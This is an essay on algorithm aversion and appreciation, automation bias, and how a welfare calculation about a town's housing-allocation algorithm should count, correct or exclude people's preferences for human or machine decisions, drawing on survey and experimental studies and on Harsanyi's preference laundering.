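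A different survey suggests that public acceptance of AI depends heavily on the features of each application. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) compiled 100 ways of using or treating AI and had 589 Americans each rate 12 of them, chosen at random. Participants ticked whether each use was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability, then rated how acceptable it was. Together, these five qualities predicted very accurately how acceptable the public found each use. People might tick "dishonest" simply because they dislike a use, so Eriksson and his colleagues also built measures that gave equal weight to the opinions of those who accepted the use and those who rejected it.

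The two results are compatible. Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues explain why some people oppose AI more than others, while Eriksson and colleagues explain why people oppose some uses more than others. Someone who is suspicious of AI in general might still oppose a machine that sentences criminals much more than one that recommends films.

The moralization study also tested whether the objection affects what people do. The researchers recontacted participants from two earlier surveys, one after 75 days and the other after 573, and gave them a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. AI use was 42% lower for each standard deviation increase in a person's earlier moralization score. If that proportion holds across the scale, people one standard deviation above the average used AI about a third as much as people one standard deviation below it (0.58 × 0.58 = 0.34). This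 shows that the attitude lasts and that people will forgo a benefit because of it. The result doesn't fully separate moral objection from inexperience, since people who moralize AI may also be less practiced at using it.

### What a human could provide

In a European survey that Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz (2022) cite, 64% of respondents chose a statement saying that algorithms might be objective but that they still preferred humans to make decisions about them. If they don't feel that objectivity is missing, they must feel that something else is, and there are several possibilities for what that is.

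One value the reluctance may express is wanting a decider who can understand what is at stake. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, reported nine studies about driving, law, medicine and the military. People objected to machines making moral decisions in all four areas, even when the decision turned out well. A belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel partly explained the objection. Limiting the machine to advice, or making it seem more expert or more capable of feeling, reduced the objection somewhat but didn't reliably remove it.

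A housing officer can imagine what it is like to have nowhere to sleep, and a claimant may want the decision to come from someone who can, even if the answer is no. Some participants in Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues' *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (2025) seem to have wanted something like this. The survey asked 197 people about ten possible uses of AI, including interviewing applicants for government support. Those who rejected a use were more likely to appeal to a rule than to costs and benefits, and some of the rules were about the need for human empathy or for human interaction itself.

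Bigman and Gray's participants were judging the machines of 2018, before most people had talked with one. If the objection depends on believing that machines can't understand, it may weaken as machines seem to understand more, whether or not they do. It would still be a principled objection in the sense used here, because it depends on what the machine is, not how accurately it decides.

People might also want discretion, the freedom to set a rule aside in a hard case. Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz designed two laboratory experiments to find out whether people value that freedom or just want a human. Pairs of students earned money by moving sliders on a screen, and the computer doubled one partner's earnings at random, so there was more than one reasonable way to divide each pair's money, such as equally or according to the work each had done. The computer had randomly drawn a rule for dividing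 it from those proposed by other participants, but the workers didn't know which. Each worker could pay ten cents to choose whether a human or an algorithm would apply the rule, or pay nothing and leave it to chance.

In the first experiment, the human could look at what each partner had done and switch to another rule at no cost. In the second, the human could still switch but would lose the whole payment for the job, so switching was very unlikely. The algorithm always applied the rule as it stood.

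| Human decider | Workers | Chose the human | Chose the algorithm | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to change the rule | 60 | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| Would lose all pay by changing it | 58 | 14% | 19% | 67% |

When the human had every reason to follow the rule, participants no longer preferred a human to an algorithm. Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz conclude that people don't object to algorithms as such but value a human's freedom to make an exception. The samples were small, and students at a technical university may be unusually comfortable with machines. Even so, the result counts against the view that people simply want a human to make the decision.

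The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that discretion works as people hope. Only four of the 20 deciders who could change the rule for free did so, and all four went back to the rule they had originally proposed. They seem to have been applying their own general view of fairness rather than responding to the two workers concerned. Workers who ended up with a human who could change the rule for free also positioned fewer sliders, 19 on average compared with 28 for those who ended up with the algorithm. The researchers suspect that weaker workers were hoping for mercy, but this is only a suggestion, since performance didn't differ clearly between workers who had actively chosen the human and those who had actively chosen the algorithm. If they are right, part of the apparent preference for how the decision is made is a preference for a better outcome, because a worker who has done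 badly expects a bigger share from someone who may take pity on her.

Some of these people might accept an algorithm that recognised exceptional cases. Their objection would then be about performance, though of a kind that the usual accuracy figures don't capture. For example, housing officers might make an exception for a claimant who missed a deadline because she was in hospital. If a dataset records that exception as a breach of the rules, an algorithm could score better by refusing her.

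People may also want someone who can answer for the decision. A claimant can ask an officer why she refused the claim, argue with her and complain to her manager, and an officer who is repeatedly careless can lose her job. This presumably explains why reduced accountability was one of the five qualities that predicted whether Americans would accept a use of AI. Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz doubt that a desire for accountability explains their results, because workers who wanted someone to blame could have chosen the human who was tied to the rule. But nobody in their experiment could question the decider or complain about her, so it is weak evidence about claimants who want to do so.

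A council could make a named official answer for every decision its housing algorithm makes, even though the official didn't make those decisions. But this would do little for a claimant if the official could only tell her that her score was too low. So the wish for an answerable decision-maker is partly an objection to algorithms that nobody can explain, and it would be a weaker objection to a simple points system that the claimant could check herself.

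### Paying to stay in control

People may also want control over their own affairs, and economists have measured its value in money. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014), participants could make a decision that affected their earnings or hand it over to another participant. They first stated how much effort the other person would have to promise before they would hand it over. Each participant's answer identified two gambles, one with control and one without, that she considered equally good.

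Later the researchers offered her the same two gambles with no decision attached, and asked what certain sum each was worth to her. If she cared only about money, the two sums should match, and any difference between them is what she had been willing to give up for control:

value of control = sum for the gamble without control − sum for the gamble with control

Suppose a participant values the gamble with control at 100 and the one without it at 117. This means she refused to hand over the decision for anything worth less than 117, although keeping it was worth only 100 in money, so control was worth 17 to her. The actual average was about 17% of the value of the gamble with control, and a large majority of participants placed some value on keeping the decision.

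This is good evidence that people will pay for something that doesn't improve their results, so an aggregator can't assume that every preference about process that worsens results is a miscalculation. But it is much better evidence for the investor in the earlier study than for a housing claimant, because the investor gives up a decision that was hers and the claimant never had one to give up. Control could matter to the claimant only in a weaker sense, if she thinks she has more influence over an officer she can talk to. The participants in this experiment were also handing control to another person, not to a machine.

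### Huq's sceptical reply

The legal scholar Aziz Huq gives the main sceptical reply in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), where he examines four possible grounds for such a right. Human decisions might be more accurate across the whole population; people have an interest in taking part in decisions about themselves and receiving reasons; the state may owe people decisions that are properly reasoned and suited to the individual; and machine decisions may harm people other than those they concern. Huq finds that none of these grounds justifies a general right. He would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would address worries about due process, privacy and discrimination by setting standards for the machine.

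The reply is strongest when it compares the machine with real officials. An officer with 200 open files may never meet the claimant. She may decide on instinct, write the reasons afterwards, and see the claimant as a type, such as a single mother or a former prisoner, long before seeing an individual. An automated system could let claimants add a statement, correct their records and see which facts counted against them. Putting a human in charge doesn't guarantee participation, reasons or individual treatment, which are features of a good procedure.

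People who want a human to decide because humans listen should want evidence that they do. In the laboratory, workers paid for a decision-maker to have discretion, but hardly any decision-makers used it to help them. If real claimants are as overoptimistic about housing officers, their objection rests partly on a false belief about the officers, not the algorithm.

But Huq's argument is about a right, and a right protects each person even when that burdens everyone else. (European law already gives people some protection against fully automated decisions.) An aggregator has the easier task of deciding whether the preference counts at all. A consideration can be much too weak to justify a right and still be worth 2 units in a sum. The reply also doesn't address someone who values the meeting itself. A claimant might know that the officer is overworked and will take in no more about her than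 a web form would, and still feel that a person should tell her she will not get a flat.

### Is an immovable objection a considered value?

These surveys support a value that an aggregator should respect only if we assume that people who say that nothing would change their minds have a considered reason. Insensitivity to benefits doesn't show that they do. A person who opposes torture may refuse to reconsider however useful it proves to be, and most people would admire her for it. A patient who refuses to see a doctor of another race may be just as unmoved by the doctor's results. Both would give the survey answer that marks a moral objection, but only the opponent of torture has a value worth respecting.

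The survey questions are mostly about benefits, but asking people what else would satisfy them would reveal more. Mun and colleagues came closer by asking participants to complete a sentence about what would change their answer. Suppose a claimant says that greater accuracy would never persuade her to accept a machine, but that she would accept one if an officer had to explain every refusal in person. Her objection then has a purpose, and she would drop it once that purpose was met. If she rejects every arrangement and can't say what is missing, there is less reason to call her objection a considered value, though her distress may still be real.

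Another difficulty is that people may not believe what the survey tells them to assume. Friis and Riley asked participants to imagine an AI better than any they had used, and some will have kept picturing a chatbot that recently got something wrong. Their opposition would look principled but would be what Antoniou calls belief-based aversion. Researchers could check for this by asking participants how many mistakes they expect the imagined AI to make. Until someone does, the 12% of occupations that stayed off limits may include some where people didn't accept the premise. The survey could also understate opposition, since people who welcome an excellent AI hearing officer in a survey might find it harder to accept one at their own hearing.

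Survey answers also have no consequences for the people who give them, and a stated preference can reveal little about behaviour. *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, a Ukrainian news report from Ракурс, describes a study by researchers at City St George's, University of London, in which more than 1,250 participants said whether they would rather take financial advice from a person or an AI. Most preferred a person. Participants then made an investment decision, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI, and could revise their choice with real money at stake. They followed the AI's advice as much as the human's.

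Their preference for a human adviser was still meaningful. The researchers compare it to preferring videos while learning more from text. Someone can use good advice from an adviser she would not have chosen. Because participants couldn't pay to change advisers, the experiment doesn't measure how much they would have given up to have a human. It does show that people can dislike the source of advice without distrusting the advice, which is roughly what those who see the reluctance as a value have claimed.

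The better evidence of a real preference comes from people who gave something up for it. The students paid ten cents for a human with discretion, and Americans who had treated AI as a moral issue passed up its help in the grading task, in some cases more than a year later. But the sums were small, and neither experiment shows that people would accept worse housing decisions or a longer wait for treatment to keep a human in charge.

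### The argument over moralising AI

In 2026 Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht also argued in public about whether moral opposition to AI is reasonable. The exchange began with Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), a guest essay in Inzlicht's newsletter. She argued that keeping AI's fiercest critics in the conversation is harder than getting its champions to build responsibly. A reader asked whether she thought moralising an issue was always wrong.

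Inzlicht answered that people should moralise as little as possible and that when they do, their views should respond to evidence about consequences. He granted that rules that ignore consequences are sometimes needed, but thought they easily lead people astray. His example was the belief, held by majorities in many places, that homosexuality is an abomination. If consequences don't count, it is hard to see how anyone could argue believers out of it.

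The example shows that an immovable moral view can be badly wrong, but not that such views usually are. Many people who defended gay rights held an equally immovable view that the state had no right to punish private relationships, whatever the consequences. Changing a view like that takes an argument about the principle, which is harder than presenting data but not impossible. Another reader similarly noted that people do change their minds on moral questions, though slowly and more often in small groups than across a whole society.

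Oldemburgo de Mello took a milder position than Inzlicht. She said she wanted to keep morality in the debate and get moral critics fully involved. She pointed out that in politics, some of the most extreme people are also the best informed and the most likely to correct the other side's misinformation. She rejected the suggestion that institutions should keep such critics from dominating. AI companies have money and lobbyists while the critics have little power, and companies can easily dismiss inaccurate complaints. She therefore thought that critics need to get their facts right and that societies need institutions that give serious criticism some force.

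Some readers thought this still put too much of the burden on the critics. One correctly objected that the studies never compared how hard it is to keep critics talking with how hard it is to make companies put responsibility ahead of profit. Oldemburgo de Mello replied that companies will comply once good rules exist, but nobody will write good rules if the conversation ends too early. Another reader suggested that people turn to moral language because developers keep treating serious questions as small ones. If so, some of the immovability the survey measured is a response to not being heard, and it might soften if someone listened.

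Oldemburgo de Mello returned to the subject in August with *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026). According to Inzlicht's introduction to the essay, she agrees that a moral objection to AI that ignores consequences could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what is known about AI and about how people come to moralise things. That is the right question, but the answer probably depends on what the AI is used for. People may want a human to decide a housing claim so that they can, for example, argue with her or ask for an exception, but such reasons hardly apply to a machine that paints pictures. A claimant who objects to both may have a good reason in one case and only distaste in the other, and a single score for how strongly someone moralises AI would hide the difference.

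## When people prefer the algorithm

Someone who wants a human to judge her housing claim may be happy for a machine to forecast the weather. Logg and colleagues point out that even in the best-known experiments on aversion, participants who hadn't yet seen the model make mistakes either preferred it or were indifferent. Since people sometimes favor algorithms and sometimes resist them, an aggregator needs to know what changes their preferences, and whether to give enthusiasm more weight than reluctance.

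### The same advice under two labels

The experiments that Logg and colleagues published in 2019 predate the chatbots that most people now think of as AI, and their "algorithm" was only an average of other people's estimates. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

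Suppose someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, hears an estimate of 163 and changes her answer to 153. She has moved 10 of the 20 pounds between her guess and the estimate, so her weight on advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it.

Within each task, everyone received the same advice, and only its supposed source differed.

| Task | Participants | Weight on advice from people | Weight on advice from an algorithm |
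|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecasting songs' places in the pop chart | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting how one person would rate another as a date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

In the first and third tasks, the difference was a little over 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The researchers showed the materials for the dating task to 119 academic specialists, who predicted that participants would give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than algorithmic advice. Participants gave it about 11 points less.

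The preference shrank when people's own judgement was the alternative. In the airline task from the aversion experiments, 88% of participants chose to bet on the model over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. The preference also shrank among experts. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, while 301 lay people gave more weight to the algorithm's. With algorithmic advice, the lay people made more accurate forecasts than the professionals, even though one piece of advice was bad and put the chance of sanctions over a cyber attack at 12% shortly before such sanctions were imposed.

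"Appreciation" may overstate what these people felt. In a further experiment with 671 participants, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, and the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people. The best policy was to move halfway towards the person's figure and all the way to the algorithm's. Participants moved 24% of the way towards the person's figure and 34% towards the algorithm's, so they preferred the algorithm but still used it far too little.

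The first experiment also shows that a change in wording can be enough to produce the preference. One group read that the advice was the average of earlier participants' estimates, and the other read that an algorithm had calculated it from those estimates. Both descriptions refer to the same procedure, so the second group had no good reason to give the advice one and a half times as much weight as the first group did. The extra weight made their estimates more accurate because the advice was only a pound off, but the word "algorithm" would have moved them just as far towards a bad estimate.

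### Capable machines and personal decisions

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much the task called for personal treatment, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. People preferred AI only where it seemed more capable than humans and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, as in forecasting a product's sales or determining a painting's age. They preferred humans for diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films, although MIT Sloan describes AI as at least as good as people at both.

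The results are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean that people favoured AI. The average was 0.27 where both conditions held and −0.50 elsewhere. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 58% of the time in the first group and 36% of the time in the second. These tendencies are real, but many people could still feel the opposite.

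The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further. In one check, Qin and colleagues divided the contexts at the median rating on each scale:

| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

The top row is the most interesting for an aggregator because it shows people turning away from an AI that seems capable when a decision is personal. In the bottom row, where AI seems less capable, people were at least as averse to it for impersonal tasks as for personal ones. This is puzzling because aversion should be greatest for personal tasks if the two objections simply add up, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the difference may be chance. Individual studies also varied widely. Even in the top left group, Qin and colleagues' 80% prediction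 interval for a new study runs from −0.26 to 0.66, so a study of a capable AI doing an impersonal task could easily find aversion.

The ratings came from coders, so the meta-analysis links preferences to how a task looks to an outsider and doesn't establish what participants were thinking. But the two scales seem to measure something more specific than how analytical or emotional a task is. Qin and colleagues had 13 coders rate each context on those two qualities. When they replaced one or both of the original scales with these ratings, they could no longer reliably predict when people would prefer AI. People didn't clearly reject a capable AI just because a task was emotional.

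The wish for personal treatment is harder to classify. Jackson Lu, one of Qin's co-authors, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people feel AI can't grasp their personal situations and want a recruiter or doctor who sees them as distinct from others. A patient may feel this way for either of two reasons, which the coders' scale does not distinguish. She may fear that the machine will miss something unusual about her. This is an objection to its performance, and a system that took in more of her medical history than a doctor has time to read might resolve it. Or she may want another person to see her as an individual, which no improvement in diagnosis would achieve.

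People can also disagree about how personal the same decision is. MIT Sloan suggests that a recruiter may see ranking CVs as impersonal work that AI does better, while applicants see it as very personal. An aggregator that consulted only recruiters could therefore report appreciation for a system that applicants dislike.

### Hoping for a biased judge

People may consider an AI more impartial than a human and still want the human to decide, so impartiality is not always what they want most. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying for two jobs, one where an experienced manager would decide and one where an AI would. On a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to 10 (the AI is), their average rating was 4.18, yet 76.7% wanted the human to decide about them. Participants also thought, on average, that the human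 would give them a better chance of getting the job. One explained that the machine wouldn't take their charm into account.

A second experiment, with 369 participants, covered hiring, layoffs, university admissions and loans. The human decision-maker was openly biased, and the AI ignored characteristics such as race, gender and age. 63% of participants chose the human when the bias favoured them, compared with 19% when it went against them. When they knew the human was biased but not in which direction, 63% chose the AI. This is the best evidence that people value impartiality for its own sake, although some may just have disliked the gamble. More than a third of those whom the bias favoured also chose the AI, giving up an advantage, at least in theory.

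Claudy and colleagues conclude that the preference for humans reverses when people have possible human bias in mind, but their third experiment supports only a weaker claim. Its 318 participants imagined applying for a manager's job after working somewhere that people in their industry either respected or looked down on. The share choosing an AI interviewer more than doubled, from 19.3% in the respected group to 41.4% in the other, but most of those who expected prejudice still chose a person. All three experiments were hypothetical, so the participants' choices had no effect on their job prospects.

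The hope of doing better with a human matters when people compete for something scarce. Suppose the 100 claimants in the town are competing for 50 flats. Their average chance is 50% whoever decides. If the officers' sympathies gave 75 claimants a 60% chance each, those claimants would receive 45 flats on average, leaving 5 for the other 25, who would each have a 20% chance on average. Compared with an equal 50% chance for everyone, the 75 would gain 10 percentage points each and the 25 would lose an average of 30, so the gains and losses would both total 750 points. Most claimants would be better off with the officers, but if a flat is worth the same to everyone, the town as a whole would gain nothing.

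### Changeable or responsive?

The institutions behind the meta-analysis describe it differently. Sun Yat-sen University's *For the first time, the mystery of AI aversion or appreciation* urges the public to recognise that aversion may come from "subjective psychological biases". MIT describes people as "discerning", judging AI case by case. An aggregator could treat a preference that changes so much as either bias or discernment.

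The argument that the preference is unstable rests on evidence that it changes with things unrelated to the decision. Participants in the photograph experiment responded to a label. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation when separate groups judged the AI and the human than when the same people judged both, and more when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), another large meta-analysis, similarly concludes that resistance is often an artefact of how researchers study it, and that it is changing quickly. The layout of a questionnaire doesn't give a claimant a reason to want an officer.

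A preference that varies from task to task may still express a settled value. Someone who consistently wants accurate decisions, and wants a person to consider her circumstances when they matter, will choose an algorithm to sort a large dataset and may refuse one as a therapist. The results on capability and personal treatment fit this description. So does the shift in the second allocation experiment, because participants there learned a relevant fact, that the human was biased.

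The responsive reading seems to me the better account of why people want a human for some decisions and not others, but it is a poorer guide to how strongly they want one. In the town, the verdict depended on whether each objection counted for 4 units or 6, and a change in survey design could plausibly shift an answer by that much. The town should therefore ask claimants to choose between the officer and the algorithm for the actual decision, and trust their choice more than the number they attach to it.

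A preference that responds to reasons can still be mistaken, because people respond to how capable AI *seems* and may misjudge it. An aggregator who respects their reasons therefore still has grounds for correcting the beliefs behind them. Lack of education probably doesn't fully explain aversion, though. Qin and colleagues found stronger aversion in countries with more education and internet use, although we can't infer from a comparison of countries which people within them are averse. People would also keep some occupations off limits to any AI, which suggests that some objections don't depend on capability at all.

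### The same standard for enthusiasm

The argument for discounting uninformed aversion is that a preference based on a false belief is poor evidence of what would make someone better off. The same argument applies to a person who wants the algorithm because she wrongly believes that computers can't be biased. Anyone who discounts uninformed aversion must also discount her preference, or find some other reason for treating the two differently.

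In the earlier formula, w = v − c, c is negative for someone who appreciates the algorithm, because they benefit from having a machine decide. Suppose the town considers a second algorithm, which would decide which claimants to investigate for fraud. It is slightly worse than the officers, and each of the 100 claimants would lose 1 unit from its mistakes. Thirty claimants dislike it by 4 units because they believe it is far worse than it is. Another thirty like it by 4 units because they believe it never makes mistakes. The other forty don't mind who decides.

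| What the town counts | Σv | Σc | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every preference as stated | −100 | 120 − 120 = 0 | −100 |
| Everything except mistaken aversion | −100 | −120 | 20 |
| Neither mistaken aversion nor mistaken appreciation | −100 | 0 | −100 |

Correcting only the objectors leads the town to adopt a system that is worse for everyone, because thirty people wrongly believe it is perfect. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, since an institution that wants to install an algorithm has an obvious reason to find out why people object, but much less reason to ask supporters what they expect from it.

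Wrongly rejecting algorithms may well do more harm than wrongly trusting them, because algorithms usually predict better than people. But a better algorithm's accuracy already counts in its favour, and enthusiasts' mistaken beliefs about it add no further benefit unless they give people real comfort. Anyone who counts that comfort must also count the distress of people who wrongly think the algorithm is hopeless.

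By this standard, some preferences for the machine also deserve protection. In the first allocation experiment, a participant who chose the AI wanted to be judged on skills and experience, not gender or appearance. Someone might want that while knowing exactly how often the system errs, and her preference would then deserve the same weight as that of an equally well-informed claimant who wants to talk to an officer.

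### When people follow the machine into error

Algorithm appreciation can also need correction, because people sometimes overrate machines. The survey discussed earlier found that people underestimate algorithms' errors in some areas. Research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's cue against other available evidence, adds evidence from behaviour. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) treat automation bias and algorithm aversion as opposite ways of misjudging how far to trust a system. They call the bias weak when a person fails to check the contrary evidence and strong when she considers that evidence and follows the machine anyway.

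In one older example, pilots faced a simulated engine fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that wasn't burning. Of the pilots using that checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

Medical experts make similar mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next forty were wrong. On those, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and among very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The results show how readily people can accept bad advice after a run of good advice, but they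 can't predict how often doctors go wrong in practice, because the researchers invented the product and made the wrong suggestions deliberately.

Some of this may be deference to advice in general. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which inaccurate advice reduced accuracy whether participants thought it came from an AI or a human. But in a trust game that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, the AI label made a difference. Players looked at another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group cooperated, but 44% did when advice labeled as AI encouraged them to. Advice labeled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. The AI label led people to act against their own reading of the evidence, much as it had changed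 people's guesses about a man's weight.

The bias isn't universal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer, and studies of specialists doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence or none. In a pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, 28 trained experts made 560 estimates with AI assistance and changed 67 of them to agree with the AI. The changes improved 29 estimates and worsened 38 that had been correct. Those 38 are about 7% of the total, so the experts were far from following the AI blindly, but on balance they would have done better to keep their first answers.

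Chatbots have made the question more pressing. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave ran three experiments with more than 1,300 participants, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people answered about 46% of questions correctly without help, 71% when the chatbot was right and roughly 31% when it was wrong. In the first experiment, participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in AI were more likely to defer to it.

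That last finding links the behaviour to the attitude an aggregator would be counting, and other evidence points the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people who held more favourable views of AI were less likely to correct its mistaken suggestions. An aggregator therefore can't assume that favourable opinions are the informed ones, although liking AI doesn't prove that someone overrates it.

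Making people less likely to follow bad advice from an algorithm does not necessarily make them more likely to follow good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public. It counts following incorrect AI advice as automation bias and failing to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in the public and 3.9% among the cadets, but the two groups had statistically similar rates of aversion. Explanations can also mislead people. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted an automated aid more after learning why it might err, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. Sheikh and Alizai recommend that doctors who use chatbots match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. By that standard, both automation bias and algorithm aversion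 are mistakes.

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that relying on a machine is often sensible, particularly when it performs much better than people at something they can't check for themselves. But some people prefer an algorithm they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools could predict behaviour reliably but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk. The town's housing officers might welcome an algorithm for the same reason. That would benefit the officers, but it wouldn't show that claimants were getting better decisions.

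## Removing mistaken or objectionable preferences before they are counted

A housing officer may want the algorithm because it protects him from blame, and a claimant may oppose it because of errors it doesn't make. The town might not want to count either preference as it stands. Laundering means filtering preferences before counting them. The town collects what people report, for example that a claimant would rather have an officer and minds the algorithm by 6 units. It then leaves each report alone, corrects it or drops it, and adds up what is left. The addition works as before, so the result depends on which filter the town uses.

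### Correcting the facts

The economist John Harsanyi described an information filter in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) included in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. His principle of preference autonomy holds that what is good or bad for a person ultimately depends on her own wants. He still allows that a want can be irrational, because he distinguishes a person's manifest preferences from her true ones. Her manifest preferences are those her behaviour shows, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences, a demanding version of informed preferences, are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for making a rational choice. Harsanyi thinks only true preferences should count. In his view this respects her autonomy, because the standard is still what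 she would want.

Forty of the town's claimants object only because they have the error rates wrong, so the filter reduces their c from 6 to 0. The other twenty objectors have made no mistake for it to correct.

| Claimants | Number | v each | c as reported | c after the filter | Group total after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No objection | 40 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Object from a false belief about errors | 40 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 120 |
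| Would object at any accuracy | 20 | 3 | 6 | 6 | −60 |
| All | 100 | | | | 180 |

The objections now come to 120 units instead of 360, so the total is 300 − 120 = 180 instead of −60. The town now installs the algorithm, even though it has counted the twenty claimants' objection in full.

### Counting the same mistakes twice

An official who already wanted the algorithm would find this correction convenient, so it needs a justification that doesn't depend on the result. Harsanyi's justification is that a person who gets what she mistakenly wants may not get what she really wants. The simpler justification mentioned earlier, that v already includes the algorithm's mistakes, doesn't require any theory of true preferences.

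Suppose that a claimant's reported objection has two parts:

c = m + p

Here m is the loss she expects from the algorithm's mistakes, and p is the welfare she loses by having a machine decide, whatever the result. The first is an outcome preference, because she wants the right decision about her flat and expects the machine to get it wrong. If the town calculates v − c, it counts the algorithm's mistakes twice, at their actual size in v and at the size she expects in m. The town should calculate her welfare under the algorithm as v − p.

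This is easiest to see when the claimant is right. Suppose that a different algorithm is worse than the officers, and that she will lose 2 units because of it. She knows this, and it is her only complaint, so v = −2, m = 2 and p = 0. If the town subtracts her reported objection from v, it gets −4, although she will lose only 2. Her objection has to come out of c even though it is sound, because v already includes the loss she fears. The rule therefore doesn't favour algorithms, since a bad algorithm's mistakes still count in full through v.

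For each of the forty mistaken claimants, v is 3 and m is 6. If everyone else is well informed, the town could record their welfare in three ways:

| What the town counts for each of the forty | Welfare recorded for each | Total for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the loss she expects | −6 | −180 |
| The actual gain and the expected loss | 3 − 6 = −3 | −60 |
| Only the actual gain | 3 | 180 |

The town's raw total of −60 is hard to defend on any view, because it combines the truth about the algorithm's decisions with a false forecast of them. The figure of −180 is at least consistent. It comes from asking people how much better or worse off they expect to be and adding up the answers, which counts nothing twice. Rejecting that method requires something like Harsanyi's argument that people's wants matter because of what they are trying to get. The forty are trying to get correct decisions about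 their housing, and the algorithm would give them more of those.

Many real objections will combine a mistaken expectation with a preference that doesn't depend on it. If 4 of each mistaken claimant's 6 units came from expected errors and the other 2 from wanting someone to listen to her, the town should remove only the 4, which would make the total 100. If it threw out every objection in which it found a mistake, it would wrongly get 180.

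### Distress that rests on a mistake

Any distress the forty feel about the machine is still a real harm. It isn't an estimate of anything, so counting it alongside v does not count anything twice. If each of the forty suffered 1 unit of distress, the total would fall from 180 to 140. The distress would have to reach 4.5 units per person to cancel the benefit.

A careless use of the information filter would also exclude the claimant's distress, on the ground that she wouldn't feel it if she were fully informed. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo makes the more general objection that a perfectly rational version of a person might have quite different interests from the actual person, who might even be upset to get what her rational self prefers.

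As Adler (2016) explains in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, the philosopher Peter Railton's version of the test avoids this difficulty. Railton asks what a fully informed version of a person would want for her as she is, in her actual circumstances. The informed version would know that the algorithm was accurate, but also that the actual person would be frightened of it, so she would want the town to address that fear. Telling the actual person the error rates might be enough. Any remaining distress would still count in the sum, though it might shrink as she got used to the system.

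### Excluding hostile preferences

A person can know all the facts and still want to hurt someone. Harsanyi therefore adds a moral filter, which excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice even when they are among a person's true preferences. He argues that our obligation to help other people satisfy their preferences comes from general goodwill and human sympathy, so it can't require us to help one person hurt another out of spite. A spiteful person remains a member of the moral community, but his hostile preferences aren't counted.

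Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses a case from Bernard Williams in which a majority is so prejudiced that its members find it very disagreeable just to know that a small minority is present. If that discomfort counts, removing the minority could rank as the best policy. R. M. Hare replied to such examples that real hatred is never intense enough to outweigh the suffering it would cause. Chang answers that it needn't be intense if enough people feel it. Giving the hatred less weight wouldn't solve the problem, because a larger majority could offset the reduction.

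The moral filter would exclude very little algorithm aversion. A claimant who wants to explain her situation to an officer bears no one ill will. The filter would exclude the preference of a claimant who wants to keep the officers because she enjoys seeing them refuse immigrants. It would also exclude the preference of a resident who wants the algorithm because he likes the idea of claimants pleading with something that can't pity them.

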